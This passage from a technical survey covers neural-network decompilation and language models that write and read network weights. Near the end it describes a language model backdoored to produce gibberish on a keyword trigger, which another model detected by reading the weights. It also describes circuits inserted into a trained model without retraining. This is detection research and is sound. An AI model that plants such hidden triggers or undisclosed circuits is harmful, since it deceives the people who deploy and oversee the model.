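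Generalization and decompilability are also less closely linked than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithms. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but not the same 56. On one task, the method recovered programs from two networks although none of the ten generalized. On another, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

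The 90% threshold is fairly lenient, and it applies before the final simplification. The published programs match their networks on 95% of inputs on average, but replacing parts with library entries lowered the match to 80% and 86% for two of the 22 programs.

### Checking more than a sample

Random tests can miss rare errors here too. Lee and colleagues trained a histogram network of Friedman's type that answered every sampled test correctly. Given seven 4s, however, the extracted program counted seven but answered six, because no training example had seven as its answer and the output layer had no label for it. They then ran a similar network on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors. A test set of 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks got every input right.

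Testing a program on every possible input works only for short inputs. Lee and colleagues also used a solver, which searches for errors by logical reasoning, but it scaled badly. For one program, it took about 100 minutes to cover inputs of seven tokens, and at eight tokens it had not finished after eight hours. Running the program on every input of that length was more practical.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed a way to check C-RASP programs on inputs of every length. This is their program for recognizing properly nested brackets, slightly condensed:

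```
open   = number of "(" so far
close  = number of ")" so far
broken = open < close
accept = (broken has never been true) and (open = close)
```

The program rejects the string "())(" because `broken` is true at the third symbol, even though the two counts are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a running total, equal to its previous value plus 0 or 1. The existing tool Kind 2 can then try to prove a property for all possible streams. To compare two programs, it runs both on the same input and checks whether they always accept or reject together. If they don't, it returns a string on which they differ.

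No tool can do this for every C-RASP program, because the problem is undecidable. If there were a computable limit on how long the test strings must be, one could solve it by running both programs on every string up to that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that no computable limit exists for C-RASP in general, though there is an exponential one for a restricted part of the language. Kind 2 can still settle many individual cases by finding a proof or a counterexample, but it gives no answer when it runs out of time.

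Jiang and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per task. In one experiment, a search procedure proposed smaller versions of a given program, and Kind 2 checked whether they were equivalent. This succeeded for 15 of 18 languages, and checking took 10 to 91 seconds for each. Like TracrBench's tests, a proof can't reveal a mistake in the reference. For example, Jiang and colleagues' printed program for "at least as many a's as b's" has the comparison reversed.

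Jiang and colleagues tested programs that people had written or their search had found, not programs recovered from networks. Huang and colleagues provide part of the missing connection by proving that D-RASP programs that ignore positions, round their results and use only certain numbers in their matrices express exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The program for the most frequent letter would be easy to translate because it only compares counts, but many others use positions or contain an unexplained MLP. A proof would also cover only the program, and the evidence that the program matches the network would still come from samples.

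### Rewriting or learning to decompile

A learned decompiler predicts a program, and nothing guarantees that the program matches the weights. In Thurnherr and Riesen's project, the prediction was equivalent to the original program 73% of the time. D-RASP starts with a program built from the network's matrices, so any loss of accuracy comes from later steps, and the user can measure it after each one. This also makes the program more likely to use the network's method rather than just give the same answers. Only the starting program is exact, however. The method then splits MLPs into simpler ones trained to imitate the originals, and these can reach the same output in a different way.

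Creating a learned decompiler takes a lot of compute, but using it takes very little because each new network needs only one pass. Rewriting requires no such initial work, but every network needs its own optimization. Huang and colleagues don't report running times. The first two pruning stages can take 10,000 training steps, compared with at most 30,000 for training the network itself, and the method repeats the pruning with many different penalties. Rewriting clearly takes less compute for a few networks, but a learned decompiler would take less for hundreds of thousands of similar ones.

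The two approaches also need different data. A learned decompiler is trained on generated programs and can be expected to work only on networks similar to those compiled from them. Rewriting needs only typical inputs for the task and a library of simple, human-designed functions. It is limited by architecture, and so far handles small GPT-2-style networks that do one task each. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be rewritten as a short RASP program.

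When a network has no short program, rewriting fails visibly because no pruned program reaches the 90% match. A learned decompiler still writes a short program, and the user finds out that it's wrong only by running it. The reason rewriting fails can be unclear, however. Layer normalization was the obstacle for all five formal languages on which networks generalized but decompilation failed. C-RASP can't express one of these languages, so the theory predicts that failure. But Jiang and colleagues give a C-RASP program of a few lines for another, the language of all strings without three zeros in a row. The network trained on that language may have learned something more complicated, or it may use a similarly simple method that depends on layer normalization in a way D-RASP can't represent.

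## Language models that write and read weights directly

In November 2026, general-purpose language models translated some small networks into code without a specially trained decompiler or a separate optimization for each network. They could also write the weights of a working network directly, without training it. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported the first such results from MIT, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

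Their main examples are small networks that play video games. These networks are plain stacks of layers without attention, not transformers compiled from RASP. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the central experiments in three days at the Alan Turing Institute and added a decompiling test.

### Writing a network in one reply

Astra received a description of a game and its source code, and had to answer with the weights of a network that plays it. It had one reply and no tools, so it couldn't run code, train the network or test it. The games came from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10×10 grid. In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle along the bottom row to keep a ball bouncing against bricks.

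The network has six inputs for each cell, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether a certain kind of object is there. Two hidden layers of 32 units follow, and then one output for each of six actions. Counting the constants added at each unit, that makes

```
(600·32 + 32) + (32·32 + 32) + (32·6 + 6) = 20,486 weights
```

The MIT group's Breakout network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the group had only one network per game. Goworek and colleagues asked for three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307, so a single attempt can score much worse than the original.

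For comparison, the MIT group trained networks of the same size with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The best one scored 25 after 500 million steps. That is probably a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported about 679 points with a well-tuned version of PPO. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that writing weights works better than training them.

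Astra could have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The networks Astra wrote for these versions averaged 515 points on both, while its network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. Astra must therefore have adapted the weights to the rules in the prompt.

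Goworek and colleagues also asked each model to write its strategy as a Python program, which tests whether the model can describe how to play separately from whether it can write that strategy as weights.

| Model | Released | Breakout score of its program | Breakout score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
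| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Opus 5 already had a good strategy but couldn't turn it into weights, much as models from 2024 could write most algorithms in Python but often failed to write them in RASP. Opus 5.5's average is low because two of its three runs reached the output limit before it wrote any weights, and those runs were scored as zero. The network it finished in the other run scored 336.

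Writing weights works much worse when nobody can state the strategy as a short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its three networks averaged 50% accuracy. A trained network of the same design reached 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%. Astra's networks were built to detect strokes, loops and bars, which worked fairly well for 0 and 1, but they recognized only about a fifth of the 9s.

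### What the units of the Breakout network compute

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT group's Breakout network are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, accounting for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. No nonzero weights connect to the brick inputs, so the network breaks bricks only by returning the ball.

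The ball moves diagonally, and the input marks both its current cell and the cell it has just left. One unit can therefore combine direction, landing column and paddle position. Here is one way to build such a unit for a falling ball, though Astra's own weights may be arranged differently:

```
u = ReLU( L − p + 10·(b − t − 1) )
```

`b` is the ball's column, `t` is the column it came from, and `p` is the paddle's column. `L` is the column where the ball will land if it is moving right. Every cell has its own inputs, so the designer can store each of these numbers as a weight on the matching cell. Suppose the ball is in column 3, five rows above the paddle, and the paddle is in column 5. If the ball is moving right, it will land in column 8.

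| Ball moving | b | t | L − p | 10·(b − t − 1) | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Left | 3 | 4 | 3 | −20 | 0 |

The unit outputs the number of columns the paddle has to move right, and it switches off when the ball is moving left. Three similar units could cover the cases where the ball is moving left or the paddle is too far to the right. Bounces need no extra units, only different values of `L` for the cells from which the ball would hit a wall.

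Astra's weights into the second layer are between 200 and 1,000, so even a small signal turns a unit fully on. In a network trained with PPO, by contrast, nearly all the weights are nonzero, half are smaller than 0.08, and none reaches 9. Astra's network is much closer to a compiled transformer, since most of its weights are zero and each unit has an identifiable function.

### Reading the program back

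Goworek and colleagues gave the Breakout network to Opus 5.5 and to Astra, in separate folders, and asked each to translate it into Python. The models also received the game's rules and source code. They could analyze the weights with Python but were told not to run the network, any of its layers or the game. Nothing prevented them from doing so, but another agent later checked that both models had followed these instructions.

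Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched its average score exactly across 1,000 games. The network ignores the bricks, so its move depends only on the ball's cell and direction and the paddle's column. These have about 4,000 possible combinations, so the tests probably covered most of what can happen in a game.

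A model that knows Breakout might write a sensible strategy without studying the weights, and its program would then often agree with a good network. Two further tests make this unlikely to be the explanation:

- Opus 5.5 and Astra also decompiled weak networks, including one by GPT-5.6 Sol that scored 14 and one by Opus 4.5 that scored 1. Their programs matched these in every state tested, mistakes included.

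- When Goworek and colleagues left out all information about the game, both models still wrote programs that reproduced the strong network's outputs. They worked out that the inputs form a 10×10 grid, and Opus 5.5 even identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

GPT-5.6 Sol decompiled Astra's network correctly too, although it couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself. Reading sparse weights therefore seems no harder than writing them.

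Thurnherr and Riesen's specialized decompiler returned an equivalent program for 73% of its test networks, in a test on 1,000 random programs. The general-purpose models succeeded on all four of their test networks, but these were all written by language models for the same game and were unusually easy to read. Each unit's few connections show which cells it responds to, and its large weights make it behave like an if-statement. In Opus 5.5's network, the units that choose the move have weights of only 3 and −3. The exact rules for Opus 5.5's network hold only for boards that can occur in a real game, while the rules for Astra's network also hold for impossible boards.

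### Trained networks give up their layout first

The MIT group also showed networks trained with PPO on Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway to Astra, and asked it which game each one played. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) quotes the prompt, which rules out using code or a calculator. When the Turing Institute repeated the experiment, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix, so they weren't just guessing popular games.

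However, they could get most of this from the first layer. It holds about 93% of each network's 17,253 weights, and the prompt labels that layer's inputs by role, such as "agent" or "obstacles". During training, an input that is never active gets no gradient and keeps its small starting weights, so the first layer becomes a map of where each kind of object appeared. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew this map with three lines of Python, and the paddle's row and the Pac-Man maze are easy to see in it.

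Astra still had to find these patterns in a long list of numbers, and it seems to be good at that in general. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the raw color values of a picture without telling it the picture's width or subject. It correctly guessed that the picture showed the jack of spades.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra reads more than the layout by training networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment and asking about each one three times.

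| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" does nothing | That the ship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action hits a mole | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the game's name | How the player hits a mole |
| A shooter on the middle row fires up and down at targets | In one run, that "up" and "down" fire shots | In the other two runs, the shooting, and in all three, that missed shots reappear on the other side |

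Astra clearly used the weights. An earlier, less trained Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly worked out where things are rather than what the actions do. It also tended to use familiar names, calling the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs.

The same kind of mistake occurred with image classifiers. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Opus 5.5 recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photos of animals and vehicles. After the experimenter renumbered one network's outputs, Opus 5.5 still found which outputs belonged to vehicles as a group, but it interpreted them by the dataset's usual order and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it discussed. It also mistook a network that recognizes satellite images with over 99% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos, and interpreted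 the output for trees as "frog".

Open-weight models lag behind closed models at writing weights and mostly at reading them. Kimi K3.1 Pro named the right game 11 times out of 12, but its own Breakout networks scored only 19 to 68. Willison ran the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop, and it identified all three games it had finished. But over 132 runs at the Turing Institute, Qwen was right only 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

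### Transformers written by an agent

These game networks have no attention heads, but language models can write transformers too. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to fill in the weights of a small GPT-style transformer with Python code, and forbade training. The agent saw each version's accuracy on 200 examples and could then revise the code or change the architecture, for 30 to 50 rounds. The agents were also asked to give the weights a structure that a person can understand.

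The tasks included 13 algorithms, such as multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates in a standard format. Opus 5.5 worked on each twice, and all 26 networks got all 2,000 new examples right. It usually had an accurate network early on and spent the remaining rounds making it smaller. Its smallest networks that got all 200 original examples right had a median of 166 parameters. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were about as accurate, but their smallest networks had medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

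For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the agent used an ancient method that repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)):

```
(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)
```

The answer is 6. The network does each step with three ReLU units, and three are enough for this:

```
p = ReLU(A − B)     q = ReLU(B − A)     r = ReLU(A)

|A − B|   = p + q
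min(A, B) = r − p
```

It repeats the block 1,000 times, because a pair such as 999 and 1 takes that many steps. Larger numbers could need more repetitions, and the tests contained only three-digit numbers.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether a short explanation captures each network. Opus 5.5 described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were fully accurate, but Opus 5.5 had also solved the same tasks without a description, so accuracy alone is little evidence that the descriptions captured the networks. The difference in size is better evidence. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks written without the description had about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions must have conveyed something about how the originals were built.

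The agents did less well on ordinary language. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. Such networks beat the simplest baseline on three of four language tasks. They are crude, but their known mechanisms could still make them useful for testing interpretability methods.

### New test networks without RASP

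Language models can write the weights of test networks directly for games, text classification and algorithms, so these networks no longer have to start as RASP programs. They can also have designs that Tracr can't produce. The language models choose each unit's function before setting its weights, so every network can come with a description of its parts.

A language model's description of the weights it wrote is weaker ground truth than a compiled program. Tracr translates programs by fixed rules, whereas a language model can make a mistake in the weights and still describe what it meant to write. Someone would have to check each description, for example by having another model decompile the network and comparing the two accounts. For the Breakout network, Goworek and colleagues found that both decompilers' accounts matched Astra's design.

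Networks written by a language model have the same unrealistically sparse weights as compiled ones. Retraining them while preserving their circuits, as *InterpBench* did with compiled models, might make the weights more realistic.

Another option is to put a known circuit inside a trained language model. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Opus 5.5 agents add new abilities to two small language models without training. An agent could use Python and run the model 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time. One circuit adds 100 attention heads and 6,252 MLP neurons to Qwen2.5-1.5B and lets it multiply numbers of up to 20 digits. In tests on over a million tokens of unrelated text, the model's predictions didn't change at all.

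Rivadeneira Quintero wanted to add abilities, but these models could also be used to test interpretability tools. A circuit finder would have to locate a fully documented circuit among 1.5 billion ordinary weights. The circuit might be too easy to find, though, because it consists of separate parts that stay off until the right kind of prompt arrives.

### Decompiling without a special decompiler

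Opus 5.5 and Astra needed only a prompt to decompile a network, not a large set of compiled examples. They can also explain their programs and give the variables sensible names, which no learned decompiler does. But they take longer for each network. Astra wrote about 9,000 tokens to decompile one, while Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler writes at most 60.

Transformers trained in the usual way are the more important case, but the evidence for them covers only simpler questions. According to Maier, Astra found every attention head that copies earlier text in three small trained transformers, with no false positives. It used Python and a method that human researchers had published. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes a similar task among ten reading tests, in which agents may analyze weights with Python but not run the network. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on these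 tests and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74.

*WeightBench* also reorders the networks' neurons so that models can't rely on remembered positions. But in the reading tasks that Marasini and colleagues describe, models only have to give a label, a location or a concept, much less than a whole program.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weights as text, without running code. It was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoned model does.

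### Tests that are still missing

No one appears to have given Astra or Opus 5.5 the weights of TracrBench networks and asked for the RASP programs. The models would probably do well on the small networks, whose weights are sparse and follow known rules. The largest network is far too big to read as text, so a model would need to use Python. It might then do best by writing a program that inverts Tracr, since nobody seems to have published one.

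The retrained models in *InterpBench* would be a harder test. Khan and colleagues' agents explained many of these models' components, but the agents were older language models, and they received the circuit, sample inputs and outputs, and permission to run the network. Such help can make the weights unnecessary. When Khan and colleagues let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work without their fixed procedure on 31 tasks, it inferred four of them from the examples without loading the network. A test of decompiling should therefore withhold the examples.

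No one seems to have asked these models to produce a complete program from a densely trained transformer. The networks that Huang and colleagues rewrote in D-RASP would be a good place to start, because recovered programs already exist for comparison.

Published answers can also distort such a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems, and Khan and colleagues point out that a model may remember the published analysis. TracrBench has been public since 2024, so models could remember its programs too. Random generators like Baker's could supply as many new programs as a test needs, with answers no model could have seen.
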